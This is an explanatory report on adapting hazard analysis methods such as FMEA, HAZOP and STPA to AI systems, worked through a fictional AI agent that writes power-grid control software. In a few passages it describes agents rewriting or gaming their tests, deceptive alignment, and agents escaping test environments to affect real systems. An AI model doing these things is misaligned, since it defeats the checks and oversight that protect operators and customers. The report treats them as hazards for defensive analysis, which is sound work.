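# Scenario-Based Hazard Identification and Ranking for Advanced AI Systems

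## Hazards, scenarios and the two directions of analysis

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for the ways a system could do harm before it does any. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and chemical processing study the parts and controls of one particular plant or aircraft, along with the sequences of events that could end in an accident, and then rank the hazards they find. Their best-known methods include failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part can fail and what follows, and the fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. An event tree traces forward from one initial event through the success or failure of each safeguard. Engineers use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for hazards in the interactions between controllers and the processes they control.

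In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) made an early proposal to bring such techniques to AI companies. They reviewed practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and selected ten techniques for firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wrote that risk managers in other industries would find the ten techniques obvious, and that companies would still need to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

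A fictional example, with invented figures, helps to explain the terms. A regional electricity company uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools on its own, to write and install changes to the company's programs, including those that control switches on the grid. Automated tests check each change, and a human reviewer then reads it and approves or rejects it. If an installed change causes problems, the company can restore the earlier version. The agent installs 10,000 changes a year, about 27 a day.

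### Hazard, harm, loss and scenario

A hazard is a source of possible harm, or a system state that can lead to harm in bad conditions. This definition combines two traditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their most advanced models are safe, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Leveson and Thomas (2018) define it in the *STPA Handbook* as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are at their worst. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because the plant's engineers can control the release but cannot control the wind and may have had no say in where the nearest city stands.

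Leveson and Thomas also exclude some things from the definition of a hazard. An aircraft in flight is not a hazard, even though it could have an accident, because flying is its purpose and nobody wants to prevent it. A brake failure is a cause of a hazard, because it concerns one component and not the state of the system. By the same reasoning, a programming error in one of the agent's changes is a cause, and the hazard is control software that sends wrong commands to live switches.

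Harm is damage to people, property or the environment. A loss is an outcome that those responsible for an analysis have declared unacceptable, and they have some freedom in choosing what to include. Leveson and Thomas allow losses to include a failed mission, a damaged reputation or a leak of sensitive information, as well as deaths and injuries. If the electricity company chooses not to count a leak of customer records as a loss, the analysts will not look for ways the records could leak.

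A scenario is an ordered chain of events from a hazard to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asks that a scenario name the starting hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. In one possible scenario for the electricity company, the agent misreads a specification and writes a change that swaps "open" and "close" for one type of switch. The automated tests do not cover that type, and the reviewer, who has two dozen other changes to read that day, approves the change. On a cold evening an operator orders a switch of that type to close, but it opens, and 40,000 homes lose power before the company restores the earlier version.

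Writing on advanced AI is often less precise than this. Safety researchers have long regarded goal misspecification, in which a system pursues an objective that differs from what its designers wanted, as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds it unclear whether goal misspecification still counts as a hazard on its own, or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. Developers tend to measure what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, so a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. Measuring how well the agent writes grid software, for example, does not show how the homes might lose power.

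### Risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and very small in the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. They wrote this as risk = hazard / safeguards. The equation is more a figure of speech than a formula, but it conveys that adding safeguards reduces a risk without ever bringing it to zero. Awareness also counts as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

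For a definition that supports calculation, they broke risk into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the opening question is a scenario *s*, with a likelihood *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, defines risk by the same three questions in its page *Probabilistic risk analysis*.

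Kaplan and Garrick warned against the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence. Suppose one kind of faulty change cuts off 100 homes for an hour and occurs ten times a year, while another cuts off 100,000 homes for an hour and occurs once a century. Both cause an average of 1,000 home-hours of outage a year, but emergency planners would not treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows how often damage reaches a given size or more. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their likelihoods, starting from the worst. In this example, outages of at least 100 homes occur 10.01 times a year and outages of at least 100,000 homes occur 0.01 times a year. Where the likelihoods are themselves uncertain, they wanted a family of curves.

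ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 definition for the most advanced AI because the aim there is to protect people. They leave out ways of handling a risk that do not reduce harm, such as transferring it to someone else. For example, insurance against blackout claims would protect the electricity company's finances, but homes would still lose power.

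### Two meanings of "bottom-up"

Engineers classify their methods by the direction of reasoning. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, calls a method inductive, or bottom-up, when it starts from a fault in one part or from one initial event and works out the consequences. FMEA and event trees work this way. A deductive method starts from a specified system failure and reasons back to its causes. Fault trees, which engineers call top-down, are deductive. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies the same labels to AI systems.

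The direction of analysis affects what an analyst can find. Reasoning from causes to effects can reveal a bad outcome that nobody had considered. Reasoning from effects to causes, as in a fault tree, is better at exposing combinations of faults that are harmless individually, but each tree covers only the outcome at its top.

In AI governance, "top-down" and "bottom-up" instead describe where the list of hazards comes from. A top-down framework assesses every system against a fixed list of risk categories or capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards). A bottom-up method derives hazards from a particular system's parts, controls or event sequences. In this sense, a fault tree for the electricity company is as bottom-up as an FMEA, because both start from the particular agent, tests and reviewer involved.

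| Method | Where the reasoning starts | Engineers' label | Label in AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A fault in one part | Bottom-up | Bottom-up |
| Event tree | One initial event | Bottom-up | Bottom-up |
| Fault tree | One unwanted outcome | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| STPA | Losses and hazards of the whole system | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| Framework of capability thresholds | A fixed list that applies to every system | None | Top-down |

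Published work uses "top-down" in both senses. Leveson and Thomas recommend the theory behind STPA because it works "top-down rather than bottom up", meaning that it begins with the whole system rather than its components. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents the PRA for AI framework from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and calls its search for hazards top-down because it starts from a general taxonomy of what AI systems can do, know, reach and affect. Assessors then have to add the hazards of the particular system they are assessing, so the framework falls between the two governance categories. From here on, this report uses "bottom-up" and "top-down" in their governance senses, and describes the engineers' distinction as reasoning from causes to effects or from effects to causes.

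### Where the methods came from

CSIRO dates fault tree analysis to 1962, when Bell Laboratories used it to assess an American missile launch control system, and says Boeing began applying it to civil aircraft in 1966. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA from using such estimates until the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, the agency relied on FMEA and other methods that don't require probabilities.

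The nuclear industry went further in quantifying risk. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed estimating the risk of a major reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of many chains of component failures. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he relied on fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. The project took three years and cost $3 million. The NRC later noted that the type of accident it studied had never happened. The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the probability of accidents and their consequences.

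The study was nearly the last of its kind. The data were thin, but the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the calculations supported. Critics attacked the summary, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977, and the commission eventually disavowed it. The NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), credits the 1979 Three Mile Island accident with rescuing the work, since the nuclear industry took up the method afterward.

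One criticism of the study is that the possible scenarios are endless and any list is finite, so the danger may lie in a scenario nobody listed. This criticism applies to every method that lists scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point, but replied that the alternatives to a reactor have unlisted scenarios too, and that an analyst can add an "other" category and consider what probability to assign it.

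### What advanced AI changes

These methods suit a power grid. An assessor can draw the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the rates according to how the parts connect. Wisakanto and colleagues use this example to show what a trained AI model lacks. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown" because training fits a vast number of free variables to data and leaves the developers with no blueprint of the internal logic. Nobody can look up the failure rate of the agent's grasp of switching rules. The difficulty is less severe in the system around the model, where the company can count how many of its 10,000 changes go wrong and measure the tests, the reviewer and the reversal procedure separately.

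Such counts soon go out of date because the agent's behaviour changes between versions and settings. If the supplier replaces the model in June, the record of the first 5,000 changes describes an agent that the company no longer runs. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that the usual calculations of mean time between failures are insufficient because AI systems change through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), through new releases and, in advanced cases, by altering themselves. Ziosi and colleagues add that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on the prompt, the tools attached and the other systems they interact with.

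A capable system, unlike a valve, can also find routes to an outcome that no designer listed. For example, an agent with the task of getting changes through the tests might rewrite the tests. A fault tree contains only the faults that its analyst judged realistic, so it omits this route unless somebody imagined it. Its probabilities can also be wrong, because tests that catch 99 of every 100 random mistakes may catch far fewer of the changes that an agent found by trying variants until one passed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that classical PRA assumes analysts can specify most failure modes in advance and is a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation.

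Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods already failed for ordinary software and human operators, because failure probabilities assume random failure and neither software nor people fail at random. Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended. In one of their cases, a car rental company in Washington State fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. A ferry's motion triggered the device in the cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived. Wisakanto and colleagues think assessors can analyse conventional software module by module, and that the older methods stop working with neural networks. The electricity company's agent, which works alongside a human reviewer, is a hard case for those methods on either view.

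Koessler and Schuett were cautious about the older tools. Their criteria excluded techniques first developed for hardware reliability, and their list included neither FMEA nor fault trees, although other researchers had already tried both on AI. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own for catastrophes that combine technical failures with economic and political events. They did include STPA, but with the weakest of their three grades of recommendation. By 2025, others were less cautious. Touzet and colleagues gave an AI example for each of these methods, and Wisakanto and colleagues kept the framework of PRA but replaced its precise probabilities with coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude.

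## Setting the boundary and listing how each part can fail

Before listing hazards, analysts decide what counts as the system, whose losses matter, how far ahead to look, which versions of the AI model to cover and who will take part. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied two safety methods to text-to-image software and warned that the results can differ drastically with the scope an analyst chooses.

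### Where the system ends

The electricity company could draw the boundary in at least four places. Each wider boundary takes in everything inside the narrower ones.

| Boundary | What it adds | A hazard that comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The language model alone | The model writes commands that reverse a switch |
| The model with its tools | Tests, permissions, installer, reversal procedure | The agent can edit the tests that check its work |
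| The organisation | Reviewers, grid operators, managers, the model's supplier | Reviewers have more changes to read than time to read them |
| Society | Hospitals, telephone networks, other electricity companies | Ten companies use the same agent and install the same fault in one week |

If the company analyses only the model, it will not examine who can edit the tests. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that evaluations in AI research also tended to cover only the model. This made them less likely to show how an assistant might fall short among the people and institutions around it.

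The boundary also affects who has to act. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) separates the AI system (the software) from the AI application, which includes the hardware and the operating environment. It makes the developer mainly responsible for hazards in the software, while hazards in the application need a wider group that includes experts in the field of use.

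*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that results become questionable when the boundary of a study is too vast or poorly defined. One workable rule is to analyse in detail whatever the company can change, and to write down the rest as assumptions. For example, the analysts would study how many software changes a reviewer reads in a day. For the running time of a hospital's backup generator, which the company cannot change, they would record a figure, say eight hours, and somebody would check it with the hospital.

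### Losses, period, versions and team

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Some were unsure whose losses to count, and wanted guidance on how far to protect the company's interests as opposed to those of users or society at large. If the electricity company counts only its own costs, and pays compensation only for outages of more than an hour, the analysts will ignore a ten-minute outage, which could be a serious loss for someone who depends on an electric ventilator at home.

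The period the analysis covers matters because people adapt to a system. In the agent's first month, the reviewer reads every line. After two years of nearly faultless changes, the reviewer may skim, and the engineers who used to write the software by hand may have left. An analysis that covers only the first month will miss the hazard that nobody can repair the control software when the agent is unavailable.

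The analysis should also name the exact configuration it covers, including the model version, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise teams to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. After the supplier replaces the model in June, the company would have to revisit every entry that relied on the old one. A new use can also require a review. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, the developers of a radiotherapy planning tool committed to reassessing its failure modes before using it on other parts of the body.

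That study also calls FMEA subjective, because the results depend on the team's experience and bias. The team therefore needs people who know how the work is done in practice. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied the same radiotherapy tool again with three medical physicists, three software developers and a number of quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the tool. The electricity company would want a grid operator, a reviewer, someone who maintains the tests and an engineer from the model's supplier. Their first task is to agree on a list of the system's parts, which can be hard. One of the 2022 interviewees had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system.

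### Filling in an FMEA worksheet

In an FMEA, the team writes down each part's function in turn, precisely enough that anyone could tell whether the part had performed it. For example, "test software" is too vague, but "reject any change that sends a wrong command to a switch" is precise enough.

The team then lists the failure modes, the ways the function can go wrong. In their text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues sorted these into loss of the function, partial performance, excessive performance and unintended behaviour. The company's tests might not run at all, might skip one type of switch, or might reject so many good changes that staff start to override the tests. They might also return error messages so detailed that the agent learns to write changes that pass without being correct.

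For each failure mode, the team records a cause, an effect and any existing check, then proposes an action. The cause should be something somebody can act on, unlike "human error". Where possible, the team should trace the effect through to a loss. Many teams also score each row for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), an engineering standard, supplies rating charts and blank worksheets. The worksheet below leaves out the scores.

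| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: write changes that match the specification | Swaps "open" and "close" for one switch type | Specification uses an old naming convention | Switch opens when an operator orders it to close; homes lose power | Tests, then reviewer | Put all specifications into one convention |
| Tests: reject changes that send wrong commands | Pass a change without trying the new command | No test exists for that switch type | Fault reaches the reviewer marked "passed" | Reviewer | Block any change that contains an untested command |
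| Permissions: confine the agent to its task | Agent edits the tests | Agent can write to every folder | Later faults pass unnoticed and reach live switches | None | Make the tests read-only for the agent |
| Reviewer: reject faults that the tests missed | Approves a change after a glance | About 27 changes a day and few past faults | Fault reaches live switches | None | Limit the daily load; plant known faults to measure attention |
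| Installer: install the approved version | Installs an earlier draft | Two files share a name | Unreviewed code controls switches | Installation log, which staff read weekly | Compare the approved and installed files automatically |
| Reversal procedure: restore the earlier version | Restores the program but not its settings | Backup omits the settings | An outage of minutes lasts for hours | Annual drill | Back up the settings; drill every month |

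Teams easily confuse the middle columns. In the agent's row, the swapped command is the failure mode, the old naming convention is its cause, and the outage is its effect. If the team wrote "outage" as the failure mode, it would have trouble identifying which part to fix.

The column of existing checks can make a system look safer than it is. The agent's row lists the tests and the reviewer as checks, but their own rows show that they can fail too, and the reviewer is more likely to skim a change marked "passed". *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, a study of fully automated radiotherapy planning, lists automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result too readily, among the risks that automation may introduce. An FMEA worksheet treats each failure separately, so it does not show how often the swap, the missing test and the hasty approval would happen together.

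Standards bodies warn against treating the worksheet as the goal. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a separate standard, tells teams to report significant risks quickly rather than wait until the document is due. If the electricity company's team learns on the first morning that the agent can edit the tests, someone should remove that permission the same day.

### Guide words

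A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how a process should run and looks for departures from it. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) traces the method to the chemical company ICI in the early 1970s and explains that a team from several disciplines combines an item, one of its properties and a guide word. For a valve, "flow" and "too much" give excessive flow, and the team then discusses what could cause it and what would follow. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes both HAZOP and FMEA among the methods that can help secure language-model systems without probability estimates.

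The electricity company could apply guide words to the function "install each approved change at its scheduled time".

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | An approved repair never goes in | A known fault stays in service |
| More | 300 changes go in within an hour, after a backlog | The company cannot reverse them quickly |
| Late | A change for Tuesday's line repair goes in on Wednesday | The software shows a live line as disconnected |
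| Part of | A change reaches only half the substations | The same order has different results in different places |
| Other than | An earlier draft goes in | Unreviewed code controls switches |

The FMEA worksheet already covers the earlier draft, but the guide words "more" and "late" add two hazards. If problems appear after the backlog clears, operators may not know which of the 300 changes caused them, and undoing them all at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. The late change is dangerous even though its code is correct. It marks a line as out of service for repair, but by Wednesday the crew has reconnected the line, and another crew that trusts the control-room display could touch it.

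HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) states. If the schedule itself calls for reconnecting a damaged line, the agent can follow it perfectly and no guide word will expose the mistake. Guide words also need adapting to each field. The 2018 vehicle paper found that the standard had none for the tasks of an automated vehicle, and the 2016 paper on robots noted that no systematic method exists for choosing new ones.

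*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes guide words for industrial AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, funded the work, but the proposal is not HSE policy. The paper's example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Under "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space, and under "overconfidence", it attempts a risky manoeuvre near people. The new words work more like a checklist, because a word such as "drift" names a problem that machine-learning specialists already know. Engineers can apply an older guide word such as "late" to any function without knowing what failures they will find.

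Chambers also filled in an FMEA worksheet for the vehicle, with failure modes such as contaminated training data and deliberately misleading sensor input. Chambers left hardware faults and "crossover" faults out of the assessment, which made it hard to avoid the conclusion that most of the AI-related hazards came from the data pipeline and the algorithms. For example, worn brakes could make the vehicle stop later than its planning software expects, but this fault would probably fall outside the assessment. Chambers presented the method as an initial step, suited to simple AI systems, and warned that reassessing a system periodically or after set triggers can miss risks that change over time.

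### What counts as a part of a trained model

The electricity company's worksheet lists the language model as a single part because nobody can yet divide it into pieces with known jobs. One of the 2022 interviewees said that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore". Analysts have instead divided the model's functions, the stages of its development, or the components around it. The swapped switch command looks different under each approach.

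*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* treats a system's functions as its parts and uses an autonomous driving feature as its test case. The agent's functions include reading a specification, finding the right program and writing commands, and the swap is a failure to read the specification correctly. Analysts can use this approach without seeing inside the model, but they have to know what the model is for. Rismani and colleagues found that practitioners were worried about systems that have no defined application or have many. The approach suits an agent with one job better than the general-purpose model it runs on.

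*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) analyses the process of building a model. It supplies a partly completed worksheet that links each stage of development to failure modes, their possible causes and known remedies. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports on the method's use and extends the list of stages. An analyst applying the method to the swapped command might find that the training data contained old manuals with the opposite naming convention. The supplier could correct this problem, but the electricity company, which buys a finished model, probably could not even see it.

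The part can also be a training method. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the procedure that aligns a model with its developers' aims, such as training on human ratings. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which the model only appears to share those aims, and the cause is that training rewards answers that trick the raters. The row identifies something a developer could change, but its column for existing checks would be nearly empty, since a successful deception is by definition hard to detect.

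Most rows in the company's worksheet concern components around the model. The company can measure and change its tests, permissions and reviewers, although the model remains opaque. Pan and colleagues extend this approach to AI agents with four levels of failure: technical components, the loop in which an agent observes and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and people who govern it. They classify recent cybersecurity tests in which agents escaped their test environment as failures at all four levels. An agent found a network route out, continued past the limits of the test and affected real systems, while oversight of the environment was weak. A worksheet that covered only technical components would have included the open route but not the failures at the other three levels.

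The electricity company would do best to combine these approaches. It can organize the worksheet by component, divide the agent's row by function, and ask the supplier for an analysis of how it built the model.

### Prepared lists of hazards

A team working without a prepared list will record only the failures it can imagine, so many analysts also use one. European machinery law has long included a list of machine hazards, and Schnitzer and colleagues compiled a similar one for AI. They classify each hazard by the stage of development at which it arises, whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and whether it belongs to the software or the wider application. Their first entry is a poor specification of the conditions in which the system should work. With this in mind, the electricity company's team might ask whether anyone has told the agent not to install changes during a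 storm. The initial list mainly covers deep neural networks because they built it around one industrial use on power grids.

Newer lists cover agents. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups failures into reasoning, control flow and action, and includes cases where the model lacks information it needs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies failures by source, type, stage of work and the ability involved. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers groups of agents and adds cascading failures, communication failures and "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail in the same way. If the electricity company replaced its reviewer with a second agent built on the same model, both agents might misread the same specification. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with the same underlying model often failed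 together.

Language models can also produce such lists. Nair and colleagues had each member of their team use one of four language models to suggest failure modes for the radiotherapy tool. The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that earlier analyses had not listed. One of those analyses, done by experts alone, had found 290 failure modes, 126 of them specific to automation.

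The three new failure modes that the experts rated highest all concerned responsibility. Staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the software had done it, each person might leave validation to someone else, or nobody might be assigned to validate the tool's outlines of organs and tumours. Two groups of users in South Africa thought these risks plausible, although they already had safeguards against them. How new the suggestions were depends partly on whether a known failure with a different cause counts as new. Experts had already listed missing quality checks but attributed them to excessive trust in the software, while Nair and colleagues counted the skipped check as new because its cause was confusion about roles. The distinction is useful because better training might reduce excessive trust while leaving nobody in charge of the check.

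Prepared lists work best after the team has written its own rows, since reading a list first may draw attention to hazards that somebody has already named. In the electricity example, the radiotherapy findings suggest a missing row for the possibility that nobody has the job of adding tests when the company buys a new type of switch.

### Results from trials on AI systems

The early studies predate today's agents and are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2022 interviews, Rismani and colleagues explained FMEA in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example. The practitioners liked its ordered steps but doubted they could find every failure mode, and thought companies' incentives and culture would hinder its adoption. These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering.

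The 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues went further and carried out the analysis, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated image generators. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. FMEA produced 22 failure modes for preparing training data, 14 for a product that combined a model with two filters, and 11 for a film-maker's use of that product. These totals do not show which stage is the most dangerous, because the lists were not exhaustive and the last analysis covered only three of the seven steps in the film-maker's work.

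Twelve of the 22 failures in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications, although the researchers had not altered FMEA to look for them. One failure, apparently new to the literature, was that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words or words used by particular social groups, so the product would serve artists from those groups less well. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they acknowledged that it is hard to validate a list of failures that have not yet happened.

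Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used FMEA on an agent while it was running. Over 220 runs, they gave an auditing agent financial documents, some with planted errors, and sorted the problems that automatic monitors found into severity classes borrowed from safety engineering. This sent 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and 243 to people. The monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the agent's parts hid the difference. The test used artificial documents and one early system with known defects, so the figures may not carry over to other systems. The result is still a reason to include rows for the connections between parts, such as the transfer of an approved file from the reviewer to the installer.

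### When every part works

The main objection to FMEA is that harm can occur when no part has failed, as with the anti-theft devices on the ferry. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, although no single component appears to have failed. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews similarly complained that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people and a machine-learning system interact.

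Users of FMEA can reply that the analysts defined the functions too loosely. If the retrieval tool's function is to "find the current procedure", the tool failed, and analysts can record that failure in the worksheet. The worksheet can also include rows for people. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* cites an FMEA of automated radiotherapy tools in which users' mistakes were the most common errors, ahead of problems with software or equipment. Analysts can also add a method that examines interactions directly. In the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues used STPA and found that one team might send its filtering requirements to another too late, a problem that their FMEA of the same stage had not revealed.

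Tighter definitions help only when the analysts can foresee the interaction. Suppose the agent makes a switch wait 30 seconds after an order before it closes, to protect equipment. A month later, the agent changes the control program to repeat any order that a switch has not carried out within 20 seconds. Each repeated order restarts the wait, so the switch never closes and the homes beyond it stay without power. Both changes meet their specifications and pass their tests, and a careful reviewer could approve each one. An FMEA row could describe the result, but only if somebody first thought of the two changes together. Analysts are more likely to do that if they trace the orders and feedback that pass between the parts.

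## Analysing how people, software and AI agents interact

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the orders and feedback that pass between the parts of a system. It rests on a theory called STAMP, which attributes accidents to inadequate control by the people or things that have to keep the system within limits. A broken part can cause this, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) also lists confused operators, design errors, missing requirements and flawed assumptions. The analysis has four steps, and the electricity company can apply all of them to the order that stops the installation of further changes.

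### Naming losses and hazards

The company begins by declaring which outcomes are unacceptable. Suppose it chooses death or injury (L-1), loss of supply to customers (L-2) and damage to equipment (L-3). The analysts then write down the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses, and note the losses beside each one:

- H-1: Control software sends switches commands that differ from the operators' orders [L-1, L-2, L-3].
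- H-2: The control-room display shows a live line as disconnected [L-1].
- H-3: Substations run versions of the control software that do not work together [L-2, L-3].

Leveson and Thomas advise limiting this list to about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe", because "the grid is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify what to prevent.

Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the control software must send only commands that match the operators' orders. If the software does send wrong commands, a further constraint requires the company to notice and keep the fault from spreading. The stop order exists to meet this constraint.

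### Drawing the control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with orders pointing down and feedback pointing up. For a small system, a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | What it controls | Orders | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Duty engineer | Approve or refuse a stop | Telephone calls from the duty engineer |
| Duty engineer | Installer | Stop installations; let them resume | A report on switch behaviour every 30 minutes |
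| Reviewer | Installer | Approve or reject a change | The change and its test results |
| Agent | Control software | Write a change | Test results |
| Grid operator | Switches, through the control software | Open or close | Switch positions on the display |

Each controller has a process model (its beliefs about the thing it controls) and a control algorithm (the rules it uses to decide what to order). In a person, these are a mental picture and a set of procedures. If the duty engineer believes a faulty change has gone to only one substation when it is actually on its way to all of them, waiting may seem sensible.

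Drawing the control structure can expose flaws before the rest of the analysis begins. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it, and pairs of controllers that can give conflicting orders. In the electricity company, the grid operators would be the first to see a switch move the wrong way, but they cannot stop the installations. The duty engineer can stop them but would not learn of the problem until the next report.

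An arrow on the diagram means only that a channel exists. Analysts do not assume that an order sent through that channel will arrive or that anyone will obey it.

### Testing the stop order

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The analysts check whether the stop order could lead to a hazard in each of these four ways.

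| Test | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The duty engineer does not stop installations while a faulty change is spreading | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | The duty engineer stops installations when a sound change has reached only half the substations | H-3 |
| Given at the wrong time | The duty engineer stops installations after a faulty change has reached every substation | H-1 |
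| Applied for the wrong duration | The duty engineer lifts the stop while the faulty change is still waiting to go in elsewhere | H-1 |

The test for duration applies only to orders that stay in force, as this one does, and not to orders carried out once, such as restoring yesterday's version.

Every entry needs a context, because an order that was always unsafe would never have been part of the design. The context has to be a fact about the system, such as "while a faulty change is spreading". "Because the engineer thinks the change is harmless" is a cause and belongs in the next step. Analysts keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, because Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method. The company could restore the earlier version after a late stop, but in the worst case the restoration fails too.

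Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe order will fit into one of them. Analysts can still overlook a context in which an order would be unsafe. For example, somebody had to think of a half-finished installation to write the second row of the table.

### Finding out why the order comes too late

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas call the explanations loss scenarios, and they start further back than the hazard, with the reasons that control went wrong. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a formal procedure for writing them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to reveal gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise it as four questions, which the company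 can put to the late stop:

- What if the controller has correct feedback and still acts unsafely? The duty engineer reads an accurate report but has to get the manager's approval, and the procedure allows the manager 30 minutes to answer.
- What if the feedback is wrong or late? The report on switch behaviour comes out only every 30 minutes.
- What if the order is right but something impedes it on the way? The installer checks for stop orders every 15 minutes.
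- What if the order arrives and the controlled process does not respond as expected? The installer accepts no new changes but finishes the one it has already begun.

If the installer updates one substation a minute and the company has 60 substations, a faulty change reaches all of them within an hour. The first three delays can add up to 75 minutes, so a correct stop order may take effect after the last substation has received the fault. This can happen even when the monitoring software reports on schedule, the manager answers within the time allowed, and the installer checks for orders as often as its designers intended, so making these parts more reliable would not shorten the delays.

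Changing the timing would reduce the number of substations that receive the fault. If the duty engineer could stop the installations first and ask for approval afterwards, the longest delay would fall from 75 to 45 minutes, but 45 substations would still receive the fault. If the installer instead updated one substation every ten minutes, the fault would reach eight substations during the 75-minute delay. With both changes it would reach five, or four if the installer could also abandon an update halfway. However, stopping before the last substation could cause H-3, so the company would have to make sure that neighbouring substations can run different versions for a while.

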